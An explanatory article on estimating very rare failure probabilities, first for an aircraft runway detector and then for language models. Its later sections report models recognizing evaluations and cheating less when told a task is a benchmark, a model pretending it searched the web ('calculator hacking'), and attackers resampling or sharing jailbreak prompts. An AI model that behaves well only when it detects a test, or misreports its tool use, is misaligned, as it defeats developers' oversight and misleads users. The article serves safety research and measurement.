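Suppose the sun is behind the runway on 1 in 10,000 approaches, and a detector misses the runway on 1% of these and never otherwise, so its failure probability is 10⁻⁶ per approach. Engineers simulate 2,000 approaches with low sun and 2,000 sampled from ordinary operation. Low sun is 5,000 times as common in this test as in service, so each failure has a weight of 1/5,000. The expected 20 failures give an estimate of 20 / (4,000 × 5,000) = 10⁻⁶, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Simulating only ordinary operation would take about 20 million runs to produce as many failures.

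Suppose the engineers have overlooked a second cause. On 1 in 100,000 approaches, lights reflect off a wet runway at night, and the detector fails on half of these. The true failure probability is then 6 × 10⁻⁶. In 98% of studies, none of the 2,000 ordinary runs would include such an approach. The estimate would then stay near 10⁻⁶, and the calculated interval would not reflect the overlooked cause. In about 1% of studies, a failure of this kind would occur. It would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to 5 × 10⁻⁴, about 80 times too high. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but almost every study would give a figure that is far too low.

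Without assumptions about where the failures are, the 2,000 ordinary runs show only that the probability of failure from all causes other than low sun is below about 1.5 × 10⁻³, by the 3/p rule. To claim 10⁻⁶, the engineers must assume that they know every condition that contributes much to the total failure probability. They must also assume that the detector fails as often in simulated glare as in real glare, and that low sun occurs on 1 in 10,000 approaches.

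### Xwing's runway detector

Searching for failures systematically reduces the risk of missing a cause. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the simulations run so far. The surrogate takes little compute to run. It predicts where the system will fail and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Every round adds three simulations: one where the surrogate is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside a predicted failure region. All three choices favour conditions that are likely in operation. Finally, the method adds up the operational probability of all conditions in which the surrogate predicts a failure.

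The team applied this to a runway detector from Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. The images came from the flight simulator X-Plane and varied in approach angle and distance to the runway. The detector failed in 571 of 999 runs, whereas random sampling would have produced about six failures. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, and it stabilized after just over 400 runs.

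The exploratory runs help the method find separate failure regions. On an artificial problem with two such regions and a budget of 90 runs, the complete method was off by about 4%. A version that only refined the predicted boundary was off by 94%, because it tends to concentrate on one region and miss the other.

Durand and colleagues used the method in their certification argument for Xwing's detector. They deliberately stopped after 33 rounds, or 99 runs, and also got an estimate of 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is 58 times their target of 10⁻⁴ per approach. The comparison is loose because the estimate is a probability per image and the detector sees many images during an approach. They suggest activating the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where they say it would meet the target. They also suggest improving the network, but telling developers only the general nature of the failures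 so that they cannot train on the test cases. To check the simulator, they propose flying some of the simulated test points.

At such a high failure rate, the method saves little testing. A thousand random runs would have shown about six failures, enough to reject the detector, since the target allows an average of only 0.1. The method is more useful when failures are rare, but Moss and colleagues tested it under those conditions only on artificial problems. In one, random sampling found no failures in 252,500 runs, while their method came close to the known failure probability after roughly 100.

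The result also depends heavily on the operating model, which is the assumed frequency of each condition. Both papers centre the approach angle on 3 degrees, but Moss and colleagues assume a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees and Durand and colleagues assume 0.3. A detector that failed on every approach steeper than 4.5 degrees and on no others would have a failure probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻³ under the wider distribution and 3 × 10⁻⁷ under the narrower one, more than 4,000 times lower. The two papers report the same estimate, but this is more likely a coincidence than a sign that the operating model hardly matters. Moss and colleagues recommend learning the operating model from recorded flights.

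Real images could not have replaced the simulator. Xwing's certification set had 3,488 real images, but they came from nine flights. If each flight counts as one independent sample, a test with no failures would only put an upper bound of about 28% on the failure probability.

In 2023, both papers described the work as a supplement to the FAA's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. Joby Aviation, which develops electric air taxis, bought Xwing's autonomy division in 2024.

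### Extrapolating from near misses

A test without failures may still contain near misses, and extreme-value theory uses them to estimate how often something worse would happen. Suppose a height error of more than 40 metres is dangerous, and 100 of 10,000 simulated landings have errors above 10 metres but none comes close to 40. The generalized Pareto distribution, which Pasche and colleagues used for floods, gives

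P(error > 10 + y) = 0.01 × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale of the large errors and ξ determines how slowly their probability falls. When ξ is zero, the last factor becomes e^(−y/σ).

With σ = 2 metres and ξ = 0, the probability of an error above 40 metres is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. With ξ = 0.1, it is about 10⁻⁶. A hundred large errors determine ξ only to within about 0.1, so both probabilities are consistent with the data, even though they differ by a factor of more than 300. More simulations would narrow the range, but they would not test the assumption that the tail follows the same pattern beyond the data. That assumption is doubtful for a neural network.

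### Proving part of the input space safe

Formal verification can replace tests with proof. Suppose engineers have proved that a network is right on every input in some region, and that an operational input falls in this region with probability v. The network can then fail only on the remaining inputs, so

failure probability = (1 − v) × failure rate on the remaining inputs.

The overall failure rate is therefore at most the limit on the failure rate outside the region multiplied by the probability that an input falls outside it. If v is 99% and the target is 10⁻⁵, the network can fail on up to 1 in 1,000 of the remaining inputs and still meet the target. A run of 3,000 tests on those inputs with no failures can show that it fails no more often than that. Without the proof, the test would need 300,000 inputs. But only 1 in 100 operational inputs falls outside the region, so collecting those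 3,000 still takes about 300,000 inputs. The other 297,000 don't need labelling, but they must still be collected unless a simulator can generate the remaining inputs in the right proportions.

Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, add a verified region to a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality and find that the bound tightens roughly in proportion to v. In their example, a network fails 5 of 100 tests, and verifying a region with 21% of the probability halves the margin at 95% confidence, from about 12.2 to 6.1 percentage points. Much of this gain seems to come from the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality, since the exact limit for the same test results has a margin of about 5.2 points without any verification. A verified region does not help an ordinary zero-failure test, because a network with failure probability p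 still passes n random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

The engineers also need evidence for v. Walker and Lomuscio suggest counting how many inputs from a separate sample fall in the verified region. The sample needs no labels, but showing that at most one in a million inputs falls outside the region takes three million inputs. Walker and Lomuscio leave open how to verify regions that contain a large share of the probability.

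### Robust answers can still be wrong

Most proofs about neural networks concern robustness, meaning that the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. A verifier checks the neighbourhood of a given image, which contains all images whose pixels differ from it by at most a small amount. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Zhao, Banks and colleagues illustrate how such proofs could bound the error rate. If inputs are spread evenly along a line and the verified neighbourhoods cover all but 1% of it, the network is wrong at most 1% of the time. This assumes that the verifier has no bugs and that every input in a neighbourhood has the same correct label as the one at its centre.

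Images have thousands of dimensions instead of one. The edges of the runway move by a few pixels between one picture and the next, which is usually enough to put the new picture outside the verified neighbourhood of the last. Neighbourhoods around even a million images would probably contain almost none of the images that an aircraft's camera will take, so v would be close to zero. Robustness also doesn't show that the original answer was right. A network that reports "runway clear" for every image is perfectly robust, even though it misses every aircraft on the runway.

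Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, estimate robustness from a random sample instead of trying to cover the input space. For each image, they record the network's confidence in its answer and the size of the smallest change to the image that alters the answer. They then draw a curve that gives a minimum robustness for each confidence level. The calculation uses only these two numbers per image, so the sample size does not depend on the size of the network.

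With 989,534 images, the guarantee is that at most 1% of the images above any given confidence level are less robust than the curve shows. It holds with 99% confidence for all levels that at least 1% of images reach. The guarantees agreed with fresh test images in 211 of 230 trials, on networks with up to 9.5 million weights. Blohm and colleagues suggest that many of the 19 exceptions arose because they had simulated new images by adding noise to existing ones. For the larger networks, they also measured robustness with a simulated attack, which can miss a smaller change that would alter the network's answer.

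The method still needs at least as many tests as the 3/p rule. To bound the share of images that are both confidently classified and fragile at 10⁻⁹, the formula requires about 1.7 × 10¹¹ images, over 50 times as many as a zero-failure test at 95% confidence. It requires more partly because it covers every combination of confidence and robustness at once.

The gRoMA method needs far fewer images because it assumes the shape of a distribution. For each image, it makes small random changes and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong label. It fits a normal distribution to these scores, after transforming them if necessary, and calculates how often a score would be high enough to change the network's answer. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, applied it to 100 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The average robustness was 99.52% for cats and ships and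 99.91% for aeroplanes. The same network got 6.3% of ordinary test images wrong, but the robustness figures exclude such errors because gRoMA examines only images that the network classifies correctly before they are changed.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose gRoMA as a tool for AI regulation. A public authority would set the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances, and the developer would have to show that the system meets that limit. This sensibly separates the value judgement from the measurement. They point out that no major AI law specifies an acceptable failure probability. Their example is an emergency braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, divided among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise. The example describes the procedure but reports no measurements.

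Levy and Perl would use Hoeffding's inequality to plan the sample size, which at 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. To show that their method is accurate, they compare its estimates with exact counts on small collision-avoidance networks and report errors of less than 1%. An error of that size hardly matters for a robustness score of 94%, but it is up to ten million times the braking limit. They acknowledge that random alterations can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the normal distribution often does not fit when the input is text with typing errors.

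The same idea can be used to monitor a network in operation. *DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) runs the network on random variations of each input and refers the original answer to a person if too few of the variations give the same answer. This can catch an unstable answer, but if the network consistently mistakes drifting sand for grass, the variations will give the same wrong answer and the monitor will accept it.

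### What a clean record says about the future

Tests can also confirm what assessors already have reason to believe, and how much they add depends on how strong that belief was. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini considered someone who starts with almost no opinion about a system. After t hours without a failure, this person should put the chance of another t hours without one at only about 50%.

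The calculation treats the failure rate λ as unknown, with all values equally likely at first. A system with rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). Averaging over all values of λ gives

P(no failure in the next s hours, given none in the first t) = ∫ e^(−λ(t+s)) dλ / ∫ e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s),

which is one half when s equals t. For a probability of 99%, the record has to be 99 times as long as the period it is meant to cover. Rushby's example fleet flies 10⁷ hours in its working life, so someone with no prior opinion would want about a billion failure-free hours before being 99% sure that the fleet will never have the failure.

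The same reasoning applies to systems that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) states that 4,602 demands without a failure support a 99% probability that the next 46 will also succeed.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor with good reasons to trust a system can start from a more favourable prior distribution over its failure probability. But a complete distribution contains more detail than anyone has evidence for, and the unsupported details can make the result too optimistic. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which avoids this problem. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend,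 and the calculation uses the prior that gives the worst result among those that fit these beliefs.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure before testing that a system meets its target failure probability p. The worst prior consistent with that belief puts 90% of its probability exactly at p and the other 10% just above it. Systems with these two failure probabilities pass any number of tests about equally often, so passing doesn't help the assessor distinguish them. Even after a billion passes, the assessor can be only 90% sure that the system meets its target.

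A stronger belief makes the tests useful. If the assessor is 90% sure that the system never fails, the worst prior again puts the other 10% just above p. After n passes,

P(system meets its target) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − p)ⁿ).

This reaches 95% after about 0.75/p tests, a quarter of the usual number. The table gives the number of failure-free tests needed to reach 95% from other starting points.

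| Belief about the failure probability | Assessor 50% sure | Assessor 75% sure | Assessor 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is zero | 2.9/p | 1.8/p | 0.75/p |
| It is at most p/10 | 3.3/p | 2.1/p | 0.83/p |
| It is at most p/2 | 5.9/p | 3.7/p | 1.5/p |
| It is at most p | No number is enough | No number is enough | No number is enough |

To reach 95% confidence, an assessor who gives even odds that the system is perfect needs almost as much testing as a zero-failure test requires without a prior. One who is 90% sure of perfection still needs 750 million hours of testing at a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and one who is already 95% sure needs none. At strict targets, 95% confidence therefore has to come almost entirely from the prior.

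A single failure also disproves the belief that a system is perfect. If the assessor has stated no other belief, the worst prior then allows the system to be almost completely unreliable, and Salako and Muhammad point out that no later record of success can change this. The assessor therefore also needs a defensible belief about how bad an imperfect system could be.

Salako and Muhammad also measured how many extra demands this caution requires. They took the prior behind the figure of 4,602 demands, in which all failure probabilities are equally likely, and kept only the total probability it gives to each of three ranges: up to 10⁻⁶, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. The worst prior with the same totals requires 46,861 demands for the same conclusion. About nine-tenths of those demands are needed because the analysis no longer assumes how probability is distributed within each range.

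These calculations treat demands as independent. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues wrote that dependence probably has a negligible effect when failures are rare, but called for further study. Salako and Muhammad cite later work showing that small departures from independence can significantly change conservative results, which is a concern for any system that processes successive camera frames.

### Finding a prior for a neural network

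Zhao and colleagues proposed conservative Bayesian inference for deep learning. In their framework, evidence from development provides the initial belief, and failure-free operation strengthens it. They divide a network's error into estimation error, which comes from imperfect training; approximation error, which comes from the limits of the chosen type of network; and Bayes error, which comes from inputs that do not determine the right answer. They argue that good development should aim to reduce estimation and approximation error to zero, as developers of conventional software aim for a perfect program.

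Even an ideal network would sometimes be wrong, because some images are too dark or blurred for anyone to tell whether a runway is clear. This remaining error, the Bayes error, makes a 90% belief in perfection hard to defend for a camera-based system. A belief that the failure probability is at most p/10 would be almost as useful, but it also needs evidence, for which Zhao and colleagues suggest generalization bounds and formal verification. The best generalization bounds for image networks are still above 1%, and the verified neighbourhoods would cover very little of what a camera records, so neither can support a prior anywhere near 10⁻⁵.

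Their numerical examples are illustrative and do not assess a real network. They identify the link between development activities and error rates as an open problem, and expect that expert judgement and experience with similarly developed networks will be needed instead. If experts could justify 90% confidence in a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, then 83,000 failure-free operations would support a target of 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence, instead of the usual 300,000. But this would require the experts to justify confidence in a failure probability ten times lower than the target.

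## Language models: rare behaviour, changing users and models that recognize tests

The most convincing answer to distribution shift is a narrow operational design domain, such as a runway detector's single task and stated range of conditions. A general-purpose language model can't be limited in this way. People ask it for recipes, legal advice and computer code, and companies connect it to tools that let it send email or delete files. A developer can confine a single product, such as a travel company's booking assistant, to a few topics, but that doesn't limit the uses of the underlying model.

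The answers also vary, because a language model usually draws each token at random from probabilities it has computed. The same prompt may get a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once, so the model's failure probability depends on both the prompts it receives and the answers it draws. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) adds the user to these factors, and lists errors in judging the answers, dependence between answers and drift over time as further sources of uncertainty.

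### A billion queries a day

At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ means a thousand failures a day. A test of 3,000 prompts without a failure supports an upper bound of only 10⁻³ on the failure rate at 95% confidence, which is compatible with a million failures a day. An average of one failure a day would require a rate of 10⁻⁹, and supporting that bound at the same confidence would require 3 billion prompts without a failure, equal to three days of traffic.

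A large developer could generate 3 billion answers, whereas no aircraft manufacturer could carry out that many landings. Judging the answers is harder, because people can't read that many and another model has to classify them. As with mislabelled images, its errors can far outnumber the real failures. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 and the true failure rate is 10⁻⁶, there are about a hundred false alarms for every real failure.

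### Easy questions and consistent answers

Even on easy tasks, the best models are still far from such rates. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently. Each of the five could solve at least one variant in every family, so they mostly had the ability but did not always apply it.

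Repetition alone would produce much of the drop, since four independent answers that each have a 97% chance of being right have only about an 89% chance of all being right. The drop still matters to anyone who wants to automate a task without checking the results.

An error rate of 2% to 4% is 20 to 40 times the mildest aviation target of 10⁻³. The comparison is harsh because the team built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The scores show that models still fail on easy questions, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Even a perfect score on all 544 questions would support only an error rate below about 0.55% on questions of this kind.

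### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how well one can estimate a probability that is too small to measure by random sampling. They used three small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of eight simple kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next.

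Small models run quickly, so the researchers could estimate the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per recipe. They chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. These estimates are rough at the lower end, because an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ turns up only about four times in that many inputs.

Each estimation method could then use up to 65,536 runs. Two methods used importance sampling, which favours inputs more likely to produce the target token. A third method took the numbers that the network computes just before its output, split each set into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the synthetic samples and then random sampling.

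Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods like the third, because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the event. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gave a particular result, but the probability of that result would be easy to calculate by treating the hash as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out two weaknesses in this work. Importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest events, so it estimates their probability as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton also adjusted their estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. Estimates from the synthetic samples avoid zeros but tend to be too high, because uncorrelated parts are not necessarily independent.

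Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, each conditional on the one before, so that nine steps with a probability of one in ten give a probability of 10⁻⁹. It often did best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the synthetic samples could do better because they tend to give overestimates. Overestimating seems the better error for a safety target, but an estimate that is usually too high is still not an upper bound.

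In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt fixed and study the randomness in the answer. They use importance sampling, training a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often and drawing answers from that copy. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, in two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights. For events defined by certain tokens appearing in the answer, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training the copy was counted.

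The precision is modest. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability on average. An estimate of 10⁻⁹ could correspond to a true value anywhere from about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁸.

### From single tokens to harmful answers

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the probability that models give harmful answers. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each.

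Part of this increase may come from the automated judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm at that sample size. But results for the other models were as low as 18%, so a false-alarm rate this high can't be the whole explanation unless it differed greatly between models.

The team also built less safe versions of each model by shifting its internal values, and used them for importance sampling. With 500 samples, this method could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, and it matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But rewording a request without any hostile intent could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is weak evidence about another.

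All these methods need access to the model's internals or its exact token probabilities. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's answers, so they could include two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with ten open ones. They turn random numbers into prompts using another model's vocabulary, then search in stages for prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive answers. They can produce an estimate from as few as 200 queries, but they warn that the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

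Methods that reduce the number of test questions needed are already practical for error rates that are low but not extremely low. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong and samples more of those. Its estimates had a relative standard error of about 1% for models with error rates of roughly 0.1% to 0.01%. Plain sampling would need about 100 million questions to be that precise at an error rate of 0.01%.

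### Forecasting failures before release

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a random answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Extreme-value theory suggests that, for the most dangerous queries, −log(elicitation probability) shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

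Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, the probability is about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A developer who saw no harmful answer in the test would learn from this trend that one is likely after release. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

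They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across all their settings for the worst query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. The largest deployments they simulated were a thousand times the size of the test. They expect the method to work when extrapolating by a factor of a million, from 1,000 test queries to a billion, but could not check this.

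*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct method used at OpenAI. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, kept everything up to a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. A grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of those measured after release.

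The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues blame most of their large errors on differences between the simulated and real environments, which they consider fixable. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation, because many rates hardly changed. The simulation was more accurate for the rates that did change.

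| Study | What varies | Failure studied | Probabilities covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Artificial prompts | One particular token | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Yang and colleagues | Answers to a fixed prompt | Mainly tokens or scores that a program can check | Down to 10⁻⁹ |
| Angell and colleagues | Answers to a fixed prompt | Answers judged harmful, sycophantic or made up | Around 10⁻⁴ and above |
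| Williams and colleagues | Real conversations | 20 kinds of misbehaviour | Around 10⁻⁵ and above |

The studies that reach probabilities of 10⁻⁹ use small models and events that are easy to check, while studies of realistic failures reach only about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

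### Conformal guarantees for text

Conformal prediction needs a set of possible answers, and the set of all possible texts is too large to list. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, solve this by making answers less specific. They split an answer into separate claims, score the model's confidence in each, and delete those below a threshold. To calibrate the threshold, they use answers whose claims people have checked. For each of these answers, they find the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is correct, then apply the usual conformal rule to these values to set the threshold for new answers.

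A failure here means that at least one false claim survives. The method guaranteed that 80% to 90% of answers would contain no false claims, while keeping most of the original text. At 90%, a billion answers a day would still include up to 100 million with a false claim. Stricter guarantees require deleting more claims, and an answer with no claims left always counts as correct. The method also does not check for omissions, so it would pass a medical answer that had lost its warning about a dangerous dose.

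*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach et al., 2023) uses the Learn then Test method to decide how many answers to draw so that the set contains at least one acceptable answer with a chosen probability. A failure is a set with no acceptable answer. This definition suits a doctor who picks the best of several draft reports, but a set that counts as a success may also contain harmful answers. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo et al., 2024) bounds losses such as the toxicity of an answer and uses the bounds to choose the standing instructions that precede a user's message.

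As with images, the lowest miss rate that 1,000 checked answers can guarantee is about 10⁻³, and the guarantee holds only if future prompts are exchangeable with the calibration prompts. Checking an answer claim by claim also takes much longer than measuring a runway.

### Users adapt and models change

Unlike weather, attackers look for a system's weak spots. If a harmful request succeeds with probability 10⁻⁴, an attacker who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. If someone finds a wording that works most of the time and posts it online, its share of queries may rise from one in a billion to one in a million within a week. Its failures become a thousand times as common although the model is the same. As with the sandy runway, reweighting can't correct for a prompt that never appeared in the test. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come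 from the same distribution, and note that real adversaries may adapt.

Ordinary users also bring new tasks once a model becomes able to do them, and old conversations contain few examples of these tasks. In OpenAI's data, the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more over the life of one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this.

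The model itself also changes often. Anthropic released an upgraded version of one of its main models on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November 2026. As with driverless cars, a clean record is evidence only about the version tested. For example, calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so no amount of testing on the previous model would have revealed it.

### Models that recognize tests

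The third break is that a language model can work out from a prompt that it is probably being tested, and may then behave differently. This has no counterpart in runway detection. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that someone was evaluating its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. It did so in 1.2% of cases in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

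Models can probably tell tests from real conversations better than their voiced suspicion suggests. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It seems to have recognized most of the tests by obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

The gap between 98.9% and 5.4% means that the total variation distance between these tests and real use is at least about 94 percentage points. Even if the model passed every test, the bound would therefore allow it to fail in about 94% of real conversations. A runway detector would fail on exactly the inputs that don't look like tests only by an unlikely coincidence, but a language model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would do so systematically.

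Some recent evidence suggests that recognizing a test can affect a model's behaviour. A LessWrong post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a programming task that tempts a model to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The post calls the result very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

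Anthropic's audits also provide evidence that models recognize tests. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. These rates come from a judge's reading of the model's internal states, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's rates of voiced suspicion. cheema objects that the card gives little information about whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so both findings concern one network.

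A larger test can't solve this problem. Let a be the model's failure probability when it recognizes a test, b its failure probability when it doesn't, and s the share of tests it recognizes. The test then measures

s × a + (1 − s) × b,

while the failure probability in real use is close to b. If a is zero, b is 10⁻³ and s is 99%, the test converges on 10⁻⁵, which is a hundred times too low. With three million prompts instead of 300,000, the developer gets a more precise estimate of the wrong number. If the model recognizes every test, s is 1 and the results contain no information about b at all.

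The test cases and the real ones are not exchangeable, because one could still tell them apart after shuffling them together. The developer could correct for this only by knowing s and a, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

Making tests harder to distinguish from real use might help. In OpenAI's simulated deployments, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations. For coding agents, the team simulated the responses of tools such as file systems, using the original code and records of earlier responses. A model that had to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows only that one model with one set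 of instructions could not tell them apart, and a later model might. Realistic tests are also hardest to build for the most dangerous actions, because a developer can't run an untested model on live systems to see whether it causes damage.

### Numerical risk targets for advanced AI

In aviation, "extremely improbable" means 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. AI developers mostly use such terms without numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept it at "low". The company's risk report supports this grade with a chain of claims that various dangers are "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Readers can examine the reasoning, but they can't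 multiply these grades together or compare them with a numerical limit.

Several researchers want risk to be quantified. Levy and Perl, for example, would let a public authority set the numerical limit on risk. Yang and colleagues argue that only quantitative estimates let anyone judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable and where to spend money on human oversight.

The physicist Max Tegmark proposed in 2025 that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system. He named it after Arthur Compton, who said he had approved the first nuclear test after the odds of a runaway fusion reaction were calculated to be slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark thinks companies need to do more than feel good about their systems, and that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for international safety rules.

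In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider limits on risk more principled than limits on capabilities, such as helping a novice build a weapon, because risk is what society ultimately cares about. But they find risk much harder to estimate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits in the end.

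The objection about reliability is strong for catastrophes. At a billion queries a day, a limit of one in three million per year works out at about 10⁻¹⁸ per query, a billion times lower than the rates of the rarest events in the studies above. Any figure at that level would rest almost entirely on expert judgement, and printing it could make it look like a measurement. But outsiders could at least see how far two experts disagree if both gave numbers, which they can't if both just write "low".

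The objection is much weaker for common and less severe failures. A developer could promise before release that a given kind of misbehaviour will occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, and outsiders with access to the data could check this within days. OpenAI already makes forecasts of this form, although its largest error suggests that a sensible promise would leave at least a 20-fold margin.
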